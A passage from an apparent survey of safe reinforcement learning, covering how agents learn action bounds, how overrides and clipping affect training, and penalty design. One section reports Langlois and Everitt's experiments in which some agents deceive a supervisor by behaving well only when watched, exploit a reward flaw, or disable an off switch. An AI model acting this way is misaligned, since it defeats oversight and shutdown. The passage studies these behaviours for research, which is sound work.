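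Researchers can measure how much the bounds reduce reward in a simulator, where an agent can break them without damage. Stolz and colleagues limited the combined output of a simulated walking robot's motors to represent a battery with limited power. An agent trained without the limit earned an average reward of 2,178, compared with 1,942 for one trained with the ray mask. Both averages had standard deviations of about 1,000 or more, so the difference in reward is uncertain, but only 0.05% of the first agent's actions would have met the limit.

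The designer's response to such a result should depend on where the limit came from. If the battery cannot supply more power, the real robot could not perform the better actions anyway, so the bound does not reduce its performance. If the limit was a cautious guess, it may be worth measuring the battery again.

A bound that ignores the state can be safe but more restrictive than necessary. The range of 0 to 1,300 watts protects the medicines however long the heater runs. But if the heater has been off and the room has cooled to 15 °C, warming it to 20 °C takes about four hours at 1,300 watts. A state-dependent bound would allow the full 2,000 watts at those temperatures, and the room would reach 20 °C in about two hours and 25 minutes.

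## Can the bounds be learned from infeasible actions as they occur?

A designer who knows roughly where the limit lies can fix the bounds before training, as Di Natale and colleagues did for the bedroom. If the designer doesn't know, the agent can start with the machine's full range and narrow it whenever an action turns out to be infeasible. This method needs no model of the machine, but the agent has to try infeasible actions on the machine to find the limit, so the method suits only machines that can recover from them.

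### The tightening rule

Suppose the action is a single number, such as a heater's power, and each state s has an unknown limit u(s). Every action above the limit is infeasible, and every action up to it is feasible. Suppose also that the limit changes by at most L per unit of distance d between states:

|u(s′) − u(s)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

If the agent tries action a in state s and it proves infeasible, then u(s) must be below a. The limit in another state s′ can be higher than u(s) by at most L · d(s, s′), so

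u(s′) ≤ u(s) + L · d(s, s′) < a + L · d(s, s′)

Each infeasible action therefore gives an upper bound on the limit in every other state. After infeasible actions a₁, a₂, … in states s₁, s₂, …, the agent can use the lowest of these bounds:

U(s′) = the smallest value of aᵢ + L · d(sᵢ, s′)

This bound is sound, meaning that it excludes only infeasible actions. It does not guarantee safety, because the agent can still choose an infeasible action between u(s′) and U(s′).

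In the medicine room on a 15 °C day, the highest power that keeps the room within 28 °C for the next ten minutes is 1,790 watts at 27.9 °C and 1,545 watts at 27.95 °C. The limit falls by 4,900 watts per degree, so L is 4,900. Suppose the agent runs 1,600 watts at 27.95 °C and the room overheats. At 27.9 °C the bound becomes 1,600 + 4,900 × 0.05 = 1,845 watts, which still allows every feasible setting. At 27.85 °C it would be 2,090 watts, more than the heater can deliver, so the violation rules out no settings there. If the designer also knows that the limit falls as the room warms, 1,600 watts is an upper bound at 27.95 °C and every higher temperature.

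If the designer sets L too low, the rule removes feasible actions. With L at 1,000, the bound at 27.9 °C would be 1,650 watts, which excludes 140 watts of feasible power. The error grows with distance, and at 27.85 °C, where full power is feasible, the bound would be 1,700 watts.

A safety margin can also remove feasible actions. An infeasible action shows that the limit is lower, but not by how much, so a cautious designer might set the bound 100 watts below each infeasible action. After the violation at 27.95 °C, the bound there would be 1,500 watts, which is 45 watts below the true limit. But if L is correct, a 100-watt margin removes at most 100 watts of feasible power in any state.

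### How many violations does it take?

A calculation for a single state shows roughly how many infeasible actions this learning involves. Suppose actions range from 0 to 10 and the true limit is 6. The agent draws actions uniformly from the currently allowed range, and each infeasible action becomes the new upper bound.

The bound starts 4 above the limit. Each infeasible action is equally likely to fall anywhere in the remaining gap, so each violation multiplies the gap by a random number between 0 and 1. This lowers the natural logarithm of the gap by 1 on average. To shrink the gap from 4 to 0.1, the logarithm must fall by ln 40, or about 3.7. The expected number of violations is 1 + ln 40, or about 4.7, because the last violation usually takes the bound past the target.

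The agent draws about 65 actions on average before it gets this close. It needs about 7 violations and 607 draws to bring the bound within 0.01 of the limit. Infeasible actions become rarer as the bound approaches the limit, but they never stop.

For 200 states that share no information, the total is about 940 violations. If the designer knew that the limit was the same in all 200 states, 4.7 violations would be enough in total. The number of violations therefore depends heavily on L, because when the limit can change sharply between neighbouring states, the agent has to find it almost separately in each one.

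The rule may also perform worse in practice than it does with uniform draws. If the agent learns to prefer high actions and the program clips its proposals to the bound, the agent will keep running the action at the bound. When action 10 proves infeasible, the new bound is again 10, so the agent repeats the same action. Subtracting a margin from the new bound solves this, because the bound then falls after every violation. With a margin of 0.5, an agent that always chose the highest allowed action would break the limit eight times, at 10, 9.5, 9 and so on down to 6.5, and then stay at 6. With uniform draws and the same margin, there would be about 2.6 violations on average, but the final bound could be up to 0.5 too low and exclude some feasible actions.

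### Tests of dropping an action after damage

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar rule for a list of separate actions. In the simplest version, the agent faces the same choice every time, and each action a causes damage with an unknown probability μₐ. If the designer accepts no risk of damage, the agent permanently drops an action the first time it causes any. It never drops a safe action, because safe actions never cause damage.

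The agent may use an unsafe action repeatedly until damage appears, 1/μₐ times on average. Suppose three of ten actions are unsafe and each causes damage once in 20 uses. The agent suffers damage at most three times but uses unsafe actions about 60 times in all. If it picks uniformly from the remaining actions, Castellano and colleagues' bound on the expected time to find all three is about 254 rounds.

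They also extended the approach to Markov decision processes, where damage may come some time after the action that made it unavoidable. Their algorithm finds all unsafe combinations of state and action in a finite expected number of steps. Their simulations suggest that first learning which combinations are unsafe can help an agent learn a navigation task.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a program that records in a table each state and action that caused a catastrophe, then stops the agent from taking that action in that state again. In a toy simulation, PPO with this table took fewer catastrophic actions and earned more reward than ordinary PPO and several other safe learning methods. The benefit was largest when several agents shared the table, or when agents faced a series of tasks with the same dangers.

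Sharing could help on physical machines too. If 20 identical machines pooled their infeasible actions, the 940 violations in the earlier calculation would come to 47 per machine. But this works only if the machines have the same limits. One machine with worn brakes would either restrict the other 19 unnecessarily or be unsafe under bounds learned mostly from them.

These experiments test the central idea of excluding actions after they fail, but they are only indirect evidence for tightening a continuous bound. Shperberg and colleagues note that their table would not work in continuous environments, because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. A classifier trained on past mistakes could recognise similar ones, but it could also exclude safe actions or let the agent repeat a mistake. They suggest using a table for known mistakes and a classifier for similar situations.

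Some evidence from simulated stock trading suggests that excluding too many actions can worsen results. Wu and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Action Space Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Trading Execution*, trained agents to sell a large block of shares in smaller orders. The agents started with 1,000 combinations of price and order size, and every 50 episodes the program removed those that scored below set thresholds. Across the three loosest settings, stricter thresholds improved the sale price on all four stocks tested. The strictest setting improved prices very slightly on two stocks but worsened them on the other two, one of which fell from 34.16 to 31.19 hundredths of a percent above the market average.

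Wu and Li's program removed actions because they seemed unprofitable, not because they were infeasible, so the result provides no evidence about violations. It does illustrate over-tightening, since the program can remove good actions along with bad ones. Their scoring rule adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, which makes the program less likely to remove an action on little evidence.

### False alarms

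The tightening rule assumes that every report of an infeasible action is correct. Suppose a sensor wrongly reports a violation on 0.1% of steps. Over 5,000 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the expected number is five.

In the example with a limit of 6, a false alarm on a random feasible action would put the bound at 3 on average, which removes half the feasible range. Five false alarms in the same state would lower the average bound to 6/2⁵, or about 0.19. Correct reports cannot raise the bound again, because the rule always uses the lowest one. If L allows information to spread to other states, a false alarm lowers their bounds as well.

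A record of feasible actions can expose some of these errors. If action 5 was feasible in a state, a later report that action 3 is infeasible there must be wrong, provided that the limit has not changed and the state includes everything that affects it. The same check works between states, because a feasible action a in state s shows that the limit in s′ is at least a − L · d(s, s′). Any upper bound below that contradicts the record.

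The agent can also wait for repeated evidence before it excludes an action. Castellano and colleagues do this for actions that can cause occasional damage and still be acceptable. Their method compares the hypothesis that an action causes damage with probability μ, the highest rate the designer accepts, with the hypothesis that the rate is lower, at μ − ε. For each result, it divides the result's probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second and takes the logarithm. It adds up these logarithms and drops the action when the total passes a threshold.

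The same test can separate false alarms from real ones. Suppose a feasible action triggers an alarm on 0.1% of uses and an infeasible one on at least half. Each alarm adds ln(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2, to the action's total, and each use without an alarm subtracts about 0.7. Dropping an action when its total reaches ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9, keeps the chance of ever dropping a particular feasible action at or below 0.1%, however long training lasts. One alarm is then not enough to drop a new action, but two are enough if the agent has used it without an alarm at most seven times.

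The drawback is that the agent must repeat infeasible actions. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) describes this trade-off between how quickly the agent finds unsafe actions and how likely it is to discard safe ones. A second trial may be reasonable if a violation only stops a production line for a minute, but if a violation could crack a gearbox, the designer should exclude the action after one alarm and have someone inspect the machine before allowing the action again.

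A long record without alarms also makes the test slow to react. After 100 uses without an alarm, the total in this example is about −69, and reaching the threshold would take 13 alarms in a row. If the machine hasn't changed, the slow reaction is sensible, because an occasional alarm on such an action is probably false. But if wear has just made the action infeasible, the test would allow a dozen violations before excluding it.

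### Stale bounds and how to widen them

A correct bound can become wrong as the machine changes. Suppose wear lowers the true limit in the numerical example from 6 to 5.5 while the bound is at 6.05. The actions between 5.5 and 6.05 are now infeasible but still allowed, and the agent needs about 2.7 more violations in each state to bring the bound within 0.1 of the new limit. If a repair instead raises the limit to 7, the bound stays at 6.05, and the agent can't discover that the actions between 6.05 and 7 are feasible because it never tries them.

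One remedy is to delete evidence after a fixed time. But if all the evidence expires after 30 days, the bounds return to 10 and the agent has to find the limits again, committing another 940 violations for 200 unrelated states. Shperberg and colleagues suggest deleting table entries that agents rarely encounter to save memory. On a physical machine, this could erase the record of a rare but serious danger.

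If the designer knows how fast the limit can change, the bound can widen gradually instead. Suppose the limit moves by at most D per day. An infeasible action a in state s then gives the following bound t days later:

u(s′) < a + L · d(s, s′) + D · t

This is the tightening rule with time treated as part of the state. If action 6.05 was infeasible and D is 0.01, the bound after 30 days is 6.35, which allows for a possible improvement without returning to 10. If the limit is still 6, about 5.5% of uniform draws from the range up to 6.35 are infeasible, compared with 40% if the evidence had expired.

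False alarms and margins are unrelated to the machine's rate of change, so D · t may correct them far too slowly. In that case, the designer can schedule cautious tests. If a false alarm left the bound at 3, the program could raise it by 0.25 after every 100 steps without a violation. Twelve increases would bring it to the true limit of 6. The next increase could lead to a violation, but the action would exceed the limit by at most 0.25. An operator could run these tests when a backup controller is ready and the machine has no urgent work.

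These calculations show that the designer has to accept some violations to recover lost actions, unless the machine gives a warning before it reaches the limit. For example, a motor's temperature rises before the motor overheats, so a program can stop widening the bound as the temperature approaches the limit. The program can't do this for a part that snaps without warning.

### When an earlier action was at fault

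The rule excludes the action that ran when the violation occurred, but the mistake may have come earlier. Shperberg and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and the last state is unsafe. Once the agent enters the chain, it cannot avoid the unsafe state, so the mistake was the action that led into the chain, and excluding the final action would not help.

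The cart from the earlier sections has the same problem when it starts to brake too late. Its final action before the crash is full braking, the best one available. A rule based only on immediate violations would mark every acceleration as infeasible close to the wall, but would still allow the cart to coast at 10 m/s when it is ten metres away.

To correct this, the program can work backwards from any state where every action is infeasible, marking actions that lead to that state as infeasible too, and repeating this for earlier states. For the cart, a single crash under full braking is enough to mark every state along the braking path as a dead end, because any higher acceleration would have made things worse. If the cart was coasting when it crashed, the program cannot conclude this, because braking might have prevented the crash.

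Shperberg and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by assuming that the agent receives a correct label for each catastrophic action. They suggest that a simulator could provide these labels by searching backwards from the crash for the point at which it became unavoidable. Where crashes are rare, experts could label the actions by hand, as they do when investigating aviation accidents. On a machine without a good simulator, such an investigation may be the only reliable way to identify the action that caused the crash.

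The tightening rule can produce false bounds whenever something outside the recorded state affects the limit. For example, if sunshine takes the medicine room past 28 °C while the heater is off, the rule would mark every power above 0 watts as infeasible at that temperature. This would stop the agent from heating the room at night as well. Including the sunlight in the state would prevent the error.

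### Learning a risk instead of a bound

An earlier paper, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005), defines the *risk* of a state as the probability that the agent will eventually enter an error state, such as an overfull tank, if it follows its policy from there. The agent estimates this risk alongside the usual action values, so dangerous actions become less attractive without being permanently ruled out.

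The agent learns risk in much the same way as it learns reward. It receives a signal of 1 when it enters an error state, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. Without discounting, the expected sum of these signals equals the probability of an error. The learning rule passes this estimate back from each state to the action that led there, so actions that make a later error likely also get a high risk estimate.

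To choose actions, the agent maximises a weighted score:

score = ξ × value − risk

The weight ξ starts at 0, so the agent first learns to minimise risk. The program then raises ξ in steps until the risk exceeds a limit ω chosen by the designer. When value and risk have the same discount factor, using the weight ξ is equivalent to giving a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. Raising ξ therefore lowers the penalty from a very large value until the program finds the smallest one that keeps the risk within ω. This automates the tuning that made the fixed penalties in the first section hard to use.

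Geibel and Wysotzki first tried this on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of which were error states. The agent moved in an unintended direction 21% of the time, and the accepted risk of entering an error state was 13%. A policy that ignored risk exceeded this limit when starting from two of the other 25 squares, while the weighted method stayed within it from all 25.

Their main test was a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates two liquids. The agent had to keep the outflow near 0.8 and, despite random inflows, keep the tank's level between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 steps. The table gives the total squared deviation from the target outflow, so lower numbers are better. It includes an earlier analytical method by Li and colleagues, which calculates a fixed plan from a known model of the tank.

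| Controller | Accepted risk 20% | Accepted risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, calculated from a model | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Fixed plan, learned | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned controller that measures the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learned controller that measured the level did best, but it had information that the fixed plans could not use. Of the two fixed plans, the learned one was better at one risk limit and worse at the other. In a harder version that also limited the concentrations of the two substances, the agent's lowest risk was 6.2%. Geibel and Wysotzki expected that more measurements, such as the inflow rates, would lower this risk.

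In the same experiment, an agent that knew only the time could not tell whether the tank was nearly full, so it could not estimate the risk properly. Giving it a record of its own past actions helped, because a long period with little outflow makes an overfull tank more likely. A learned action bound would also need information about how full the tank is.

The risk limit applies to the final policy, not to the agent's behaviour during training. In the simulation, the agent learned about errors by entering error states, and nothing limited how often it did so. On a real tank, this method would therefore need a separate check to prevent spills during training.

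### Expanding from a small safe set

The opposite strategy starts with a few actions known to be safe and adds others only when the evidence shows they are safe too. If its assumptions hold, the agent can find the limit without exceeding it.

In the previous section, a cautious estimate of the heater's effect, 0.00025 °C per extra watt, set the bound at 1,690 watts with the medicine room at 27.9 °C. When the agent tries this power, the room reaches only 27.98 °C, because the true effect is 0.0002 °C per watt. The remaining 0.02 °C raises the bound for 27.9 °C by 80 watts, to 1,770. A second trial, at the new bound, raises it to 1,786 watts, close to the true limit of 1,790, without a violation.

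This works because the thermometer shows how close the room came to its limit. If the agent learned only whether each action was feasible, a successful trial at 1,690 watts would prove that lower settings were safe but give no grounds for trying 1,691. Expanding the bounds therefore requires a more informative measurement than tightening them does.

Many expansion methods use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a quantity at untried points and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty usually grows with distance from the data. The agent tries a new action only if even a pessimistic prediction stays within the limit, and each result reduces the uncertainty nearby. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes several such methods and argues that they did not establish how large the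 safe set could ultimately become.

Yang and colleagues' own method, *safe equilibrium exploration* (SEE), represents uncertainty as a set of possible next states for every state and action. It starts with a rough model whose sets must contain the true next state, and repeats the following steps:

1. The program finds the *feasible zone*, the largest collection of state-action pairs from which the agent can always continue without breaking a limit, whichever of the possible next states occurs.
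2. The agent explores this zone, and the program replaces the possible next states there with those it observed.
3. The program uses these observations to rule out some of the possible next states outside the zone, on the assumption that similar states and actions lead to similar results.

The smaller sets allow a larger feasible zone in the next round. The process stops when neither the zone nor the model changes, which Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium. They prove that the zone never shrinks in the idealised method, and that it can grow only if observations inside it provide some information about what happens outside. In the earlier example of 200 states that share nothing, an expansion method could not move beyond the states it started with.

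SEE had no violations in three simulated tasks. It found all of the largest possible feasible zone in the first, 96% of it in a task where a unicycle had to avoid an obstacle, and 52% in a pendulum task. But the results depended heavily on the value assumed for the constant L, which here limits how much the next state can change when the current state or action changes. The table shows the effect of L in the first task, where the true value was 1.73.

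| Assumed L | Rounds before expansion stopped | Share of the largest feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An estimate only 16% too high stopped the expansion almost at once. When Yang and colleagues removed the small region where the initial model was exact, SEE found only 0.04% of the zone.

They recommend starting with a high estimate of L and lowering it until the zone grows to a useful size, but never below the true value. On a real machine, the designer would not know when the estimate had reached the true value, so they could lower it too far and lose the safety guarantee without noticing. An estimate that is too low makes expansion allow infeasible actions, whereas it makes tightening remove feasible ones.

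The method is also still limited to small problems. The first task had 1,271 states and five actions, or 6,355 combinations. The worst-case computing time grows with the cube of that number and with the cube of the number of possible next states for each combination. Doubling the number of values for the action and for each of the two state dimensions would multiply the combinations by 8 and the possible next states by about 4, so the worst-case time would grow about 33,000-fold. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with neural networks, but these would only approximate the feasible zone, which the grid method calculates exactly.

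An expanding agent can still learn from an infeasible action if one occurs. Suppose the designer of the medicine room had assumed that each watt adds at most 0.0001 °C. From 1,290 watts, which holds the room at 27.9 °C, the agent would immediately try full power, and the room would reach 28.042 °C. The extra 710 watts would have raised the temperature by 0.142 °C, so the effect must be at least 0.0002 °C per watt. Lowering the bound only in this state would leave the same error in every other state, so the program should correct the assumed coefficient and recalculate all the bounds.

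## What does the agent learn from a replaced action, and is it safe without the override?

When a verifier replaces an action or a bound clips it, the machine executes a different action from the one the agent selected. The learning algorithm has to credit the result to one of the two, and which one it credits affects whether the agent learns to respect the limit, ignores it or comes to depend on the override.

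### One transition, stored three ways

Suppose a leak has left the medicine room damp and the operator wants to dry it out. The reward for each ten-minute step is the number of degrees above 20 °C at the end of the step, and the limit is still 28 °C. The room is at 27.9 °C and it is 15 °C outside. The agent chooses a heater power of 2,000 watts, and the safety layer lowers this to 1,790. The room reaches 28 °C, so the reward is 8. We ignore later rewards to keep the arithmetic short.

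If the replay buffer stores the intended action, the agent learns that 2,000, 1,900 and 1,800 watts all earn a reward of 8, because the safety layer reduces each of them to 1,790 watts. These estimates are correct while the safety layer is on, but they give the agent no reason to choose less power.

If the buffer stores the executed action, the agent learns that 1,790 watts earns a reward of 8. From lower settings it also learns that each extra watt adds 0.0002. A neural network that extrapolates this trend predicts 8.042 for 2,000 watts. The heater would produce that reward, but the estimate leaves out the violation. The agent therefore keeps choosing 2,000 watts, and the buffer never receives an entry that would lower the estimate.

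The third option is to store the intended action and subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Suppose the penalty is 10 times the square of the correction in kilowatts. Correcting 2,000 watts to 1,790 is a change of 0.21 kilowatts, so the penalty is 0.44 and the reward falls from 8 to 7.56. The reward for an intended 1,850 watts is 7.96, and for 1,790 watts it is still 8. The estimates now peak at the limit, which gives the agent a reason to move there. The buffer can also hold a second entry with the executed action and the full reward, because the heater did run at 1,790 watts.

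*On the Feasibility Guarantees of Deep Reinforcement Learning Solutions* (2023) combines parts of these options for an agent that operates an electricity distribution network. The method builds a convex region of feasible actions, called the feasibility diamond, inside the limits set by the power-flow equations. It moves any action outside the diamond to its surface, trains on the moved action and subtracts a penalty for the distance moved. In tests on three distribution systems, combining this change to exploration with a soft penalty worked best.

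In principle, this combination can penalise the wrong action. In the heater example, the entry for 1,790 watts would have a reward of 7.56 when the safety layer had produced that setting, but 8 when the agent had chosen it. Averaging the two rewards would make a good action look worse than it is, though a small penalty limits the error.

### Why on-policy methods need the intended action

*Safety Filtering While Training* advises storing the intended action for on-policy methods, while off-policy methods can use either the intended action or its replacement. An on-policy method such as PPO makes an action more or less likely depending on whether it turned out better or worse than expected, which only makes sense if the policy drew that action.

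Suppose the policy draws heater settings from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,900 watts and a standard deviation of 50. Nearly every draw is above the 1,790-watt limit, so the heater nearly always runs at 1,790 watts and the result is the same each time. If the algorithm learns from the intended actions, draws above and below the mean move the policy in opposite directions and cancel out. If it learns from the executed actions, nearly every update is based on an action 110 watts below the mean. When the result is slightly worse than expected, the update moves the mean away from 1,790 watts, further above the limit.

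An off-policy critic doesn't have this problem, because it estimates the value of an action whether it came from the agent or the override. The executed action and its result are valid data about the machine, but they include no information about the actions that the override blocked.

### The modified-action Markov decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse what agents learn when something changes their actions, whether an override, a human supervisor or a damaged motor. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function to an ordinary Markov decision process:

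P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without any modification, it equals the policy's probability of choosing a. The function can depend on the whole policy, not just the action proposed now, so it can describe a supervisor who first examines what the agent would do in other situations.

The agents that Langlois and Everitt analyse all observe the executed action and learn from it, but they estimate future reward differently. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if an override would block it, so it converges to the policy that would be best if nothing modified the actions. Sarsa uses the value of one particular next action, and Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws that action from the agent's own policy and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa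 uses the action that the machine executes next, so it takes later overrides into account but ignores any override of the present action. In some problems, empirical Sarsa has no solution to converge to.

Evolution strategies instead try out whole policies and favour those that collect more reward, so they adapt to the override in any way that increases it, including misleading the verifier.

Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, but one trains an agent that ignores overrides and the other trains an agent that anticipates them. Whether a method is on-policy therefore doesn't determine how its agent will respond to overrides.

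Like Singh and colleagues' theorems, the convergence results require that every action be tried infinitely often. This can't happen if a verifier always blocks an action, and Langlois and Everitt note that epsilon-greedy exploration doesn't guarantee it once actions are modified. The theory therefore suits a supervisor who intervenes occasionally better than a verifier that catches every unsafe action.

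Their first experiment tests whether agents deceive a supervisor. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. It earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality for completing the task properly, and one point more in either setting for exploiting the flaw. If the agent enters reality, the supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points.

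The other two experiments take place on small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
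| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | Yes | No |

In the first experiment, all 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the policy shown. Based on the stated rewards, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earn an average of −2.6 per episode because the supervisor keeps catching them. Empirical Sarsa earns 0.6 and the evolution strategy 2.7, while an agent that always completed the real task would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earns the most because it behaves well only where the supervisor is looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be preferable, since they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

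The grid experiments show a drawback of ignoring modifications. Q-learning doesn't account for changes to its later actions, so it leaves the off switch alone but also drinks the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can treat the two cases differently by choosing which action to store. If the agent learns from its intended moves, the random moves become part of how the world responds, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky.

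If a person sometimes stops a robot, storing the executed action gives a Q-learning agent no incentive to evade that person. Storing the intended action lets an agent learn to compensate for a worn gearbox that distorts its commands. Storing the intended action works only when the change depends on the proposed action, not when a supervisor examines the whole policy.

### Why clipping stops the policy from learning

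Actor-critic methods have a further difficulty when the actor's output is beyond a bound. Let x be the output, θ one of the actor's weights and U the upper bound, so that the executed action is a = min(x, U). An actor trained through the clipping step changes θ according to

dQ/dθ = (dQ/da) · (da/dx) · (dx/dθ)

The middle term is 1 when x is below U, because the action then moves with the output. When x is above U, the action stays at U as x changes, so the term is 0 and the whole product is 0. The critic may assign a much higher value to less heating, but the actor receives no gradient from it.

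Leaving the clipping out of the formula and training the critic on intended actions doesn't necessarily help. All intended actions above U lead to the same result, so an accurate critic gives them the same value, and its slope there is also zero.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove that both problems come from what they call *action aliasing*. An override that moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one turns many intended actions into the same executed action. They compare agents that treat the override as part of the environment with agents that treat it as the last layer of their own policy. In principle, both kinds of agent can reach equally good policies. The two approaches make identical updates for a class of on-policy methods that use random policies and learn the values of states instead of actions.

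They differ for actors that output a single action without randomness. When the override is part of the policy, the exact derivative is always zero in the direction at right angles to the limit. If the agent proposes 2,000 watts for each of the two heaters that share a 3,000-watt circuit, the override runs both at 1,500. Lowering both proposals by 100 watts would leave the heaters at 1,500, so the actor gets no signal to lower them together. It can still learn to shift power from one heater to the other. At a corner where two limits meet, it may be unable to learn in any direction.

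When the override is part of the environment, the critic has to learn the flat region from data, and it rarely does so perfectly. Its errors can leave a slope that helps move the actor out of that region. Markgraf and colleagues tested this with TD3, an off-policy actor-critic method, on four simulated tasks. Without any repair, treating the override as part of the environment worked clearly better than placing it inside the policy on three of the tasks. Several runs with the override inside the policy failed to converge.

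### Pulling the output back

Di Natale and colleagues repair clipping by adding a squared distance to the actor's objective. The actor maximises

Q(s, x) − (λ/2)(x − a)²

Inside the bounds, the extra term has no effect in their derivation, so the update is the usual one. Above the upper bound, a equals U and the derivative with respect to x is

dQ/dx − λ(x − U)

The second part pulls the output back towards the bound, more strongly the further away it is. In their bedroom, where 1 means full heating, suppose the bound is 0.5, the output is 0.8 and λ is 100, the value they used. The pull is then 100 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 30. If the critic's slope is 5 towards more heating, the two balance at an output of 0.5 + 5/100 = 0.55. This is still slightly above the bound, so the program has to keep clipping the output.

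The distance appears only in the actor's update, so the critic still learns the true values of the executed actions. When Di Natale and colleagues put the same penalty in the reward, it also changed the critic's estimates. They had to lower λ to 10 because larger penalties made training unstable. The reward-shaping agents learned more slowly in the bedroom, which is consistent with this.

The actor-only penalty is also limited because it accounts for only one step at a time and can pull an output only as far as the boundary. By contrast, a penalty in the reward counts towards the long-term value of an action, so it can teach the agent to avoid situations that lead to many corrections later.

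Markgraf and colleagues combine the two ideas with a *penalty critic*, a separate network that estimates the total future penalty for corrections. The ordinary critic still learns only from the task reward. With the override inside the policy, both the penalty critic and the one-step distance penalty improved TD3 on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better at balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone and managing a building's energy. The one-step penalty did slightly better in a navigation task, where the best safe path runs along the edge of the forbidden region and there is no reason to stay further away from it.

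On every task, at least one of these repaired agents matched or beat an agent trained with the override in the environment and a penalty in the reward. But training them took about 3 to 12 times as long, because the program had to differentiate through the override's calculation. For many machines, the simpler combination of override and penalty may be good enough.

### Penalties for triggering the override

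Many designers subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the override acts. Thumm and colleagues tried this in the simulated task where a robot must press the right button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per failsafe stop did not change how often the robot stopped. A penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid stops above all else, and its task performance collapsed.

The useful range of penalties can be narrow if most routes in a task have similar trade-offs. Suppose a short route past an obstacle triggers one stop but, before any penalty, earns 0.05 more than a detour. With a penalty of 0.04, the short route is still better, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. With a penalty of 0.06, the detour is better. If most other routes are similar, that small increase takes the agent from ignoring the penalty to avoiding stops almost everywhere. A fixed penalty is also the same for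 a tiny correction as for a large one.

*Safety Filtering While Training* got its best results with a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, but this kind of penalty needs tuning. In Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum task, TD3 with the override in the environment had an average return of −11.5 and needed almost no corrections. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.1 lowered the return to −13.2, and a weight of 0.5 lowered it to −29.3. Returns varied widely between runs, so the smaller drop may be due to chance, but the larger one suggests that a penalty can do considerable harm even when there is almost nothing to correct.

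Thumm and colleagues also tried a method that adjusts the penalty's weight during training, raising it when stops exceed a set threshold and lowering it when they fall below. In the navigation tasks, this agent earned less reward than one whose movements the program shortened before they could trigger a stop. In the task with a robot arm and a person, the self-tuning agent never learned to perform well with few stops, even after an extensive search over its settings.

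Random replacement and shortened movements reduced stops in that task, but both are further overrides, and the agent doesn't learn to propose better actions from them alone.

### Learning from forbidden actions

Some machines simply reject a forbidden command and stay as they are. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, show that Q-learning gets very little information from such a rejection. The reward is 0 and the next state is the same as the current one, so the learning rule moves the value of the rejected action towards

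0 + γ · max Q(s, a′)

If the best permitted action is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, the rejected action is worth 0.99. A neural network may need a lot of data to detect this 0.01 difference, and until then the agent will keep choosing forbidden actions.

Their remedy is to use the rejection itself as a training signal. An extra loss penalises the network whenever a forbidden action's value is not at least a margin m below that of every valid action:

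Q(s, forbidden) ≤ Q(s, valid) − m

With m at 0.1, the gap is ten times as large as in the example. Applying this rule requires knowing which actions are valid in each state, but the agent usually tries only one action per state. A second network therefore learns to predict which actions are valid. It trains only on the actions that the agent has tried, because the others have no labels.

Seurin and colleagues tested the method in a maze where each room accepts only 3 of 15 actions. An ordinary DQN reached the exit in only about 20% of episodes. It usually learned to cross one kind of room but kept choosing forbidden actions in the others. The agent with the extra loss chose far fewer forbidden actions and learned a near-optimal policy. In a text-based game that rejects most of its 46 commands, DQN succeeded about half the time. Adding the loss again led to fewer rejections and more success.

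A wrong prediction does less harm here than under a rule that permanently removes actions. The second network only shifts the value estimates, so the agent can still try a misclassified action, and the result then corrects the network. The drawback is that the values of forbidden actions no longer predict reward.

The method also assumes that a rejected command has no consequences. This may be true of a robot standing still, but a moving cart keeps rolling when its controller ignores a command.

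### What happens when the override is removed

When an agent trains with an override, the executed actions reflect both of them, so they don't show what the agent would do alone. Even if the machine never breaks a limit during training, the agent may be unsafe without the override.

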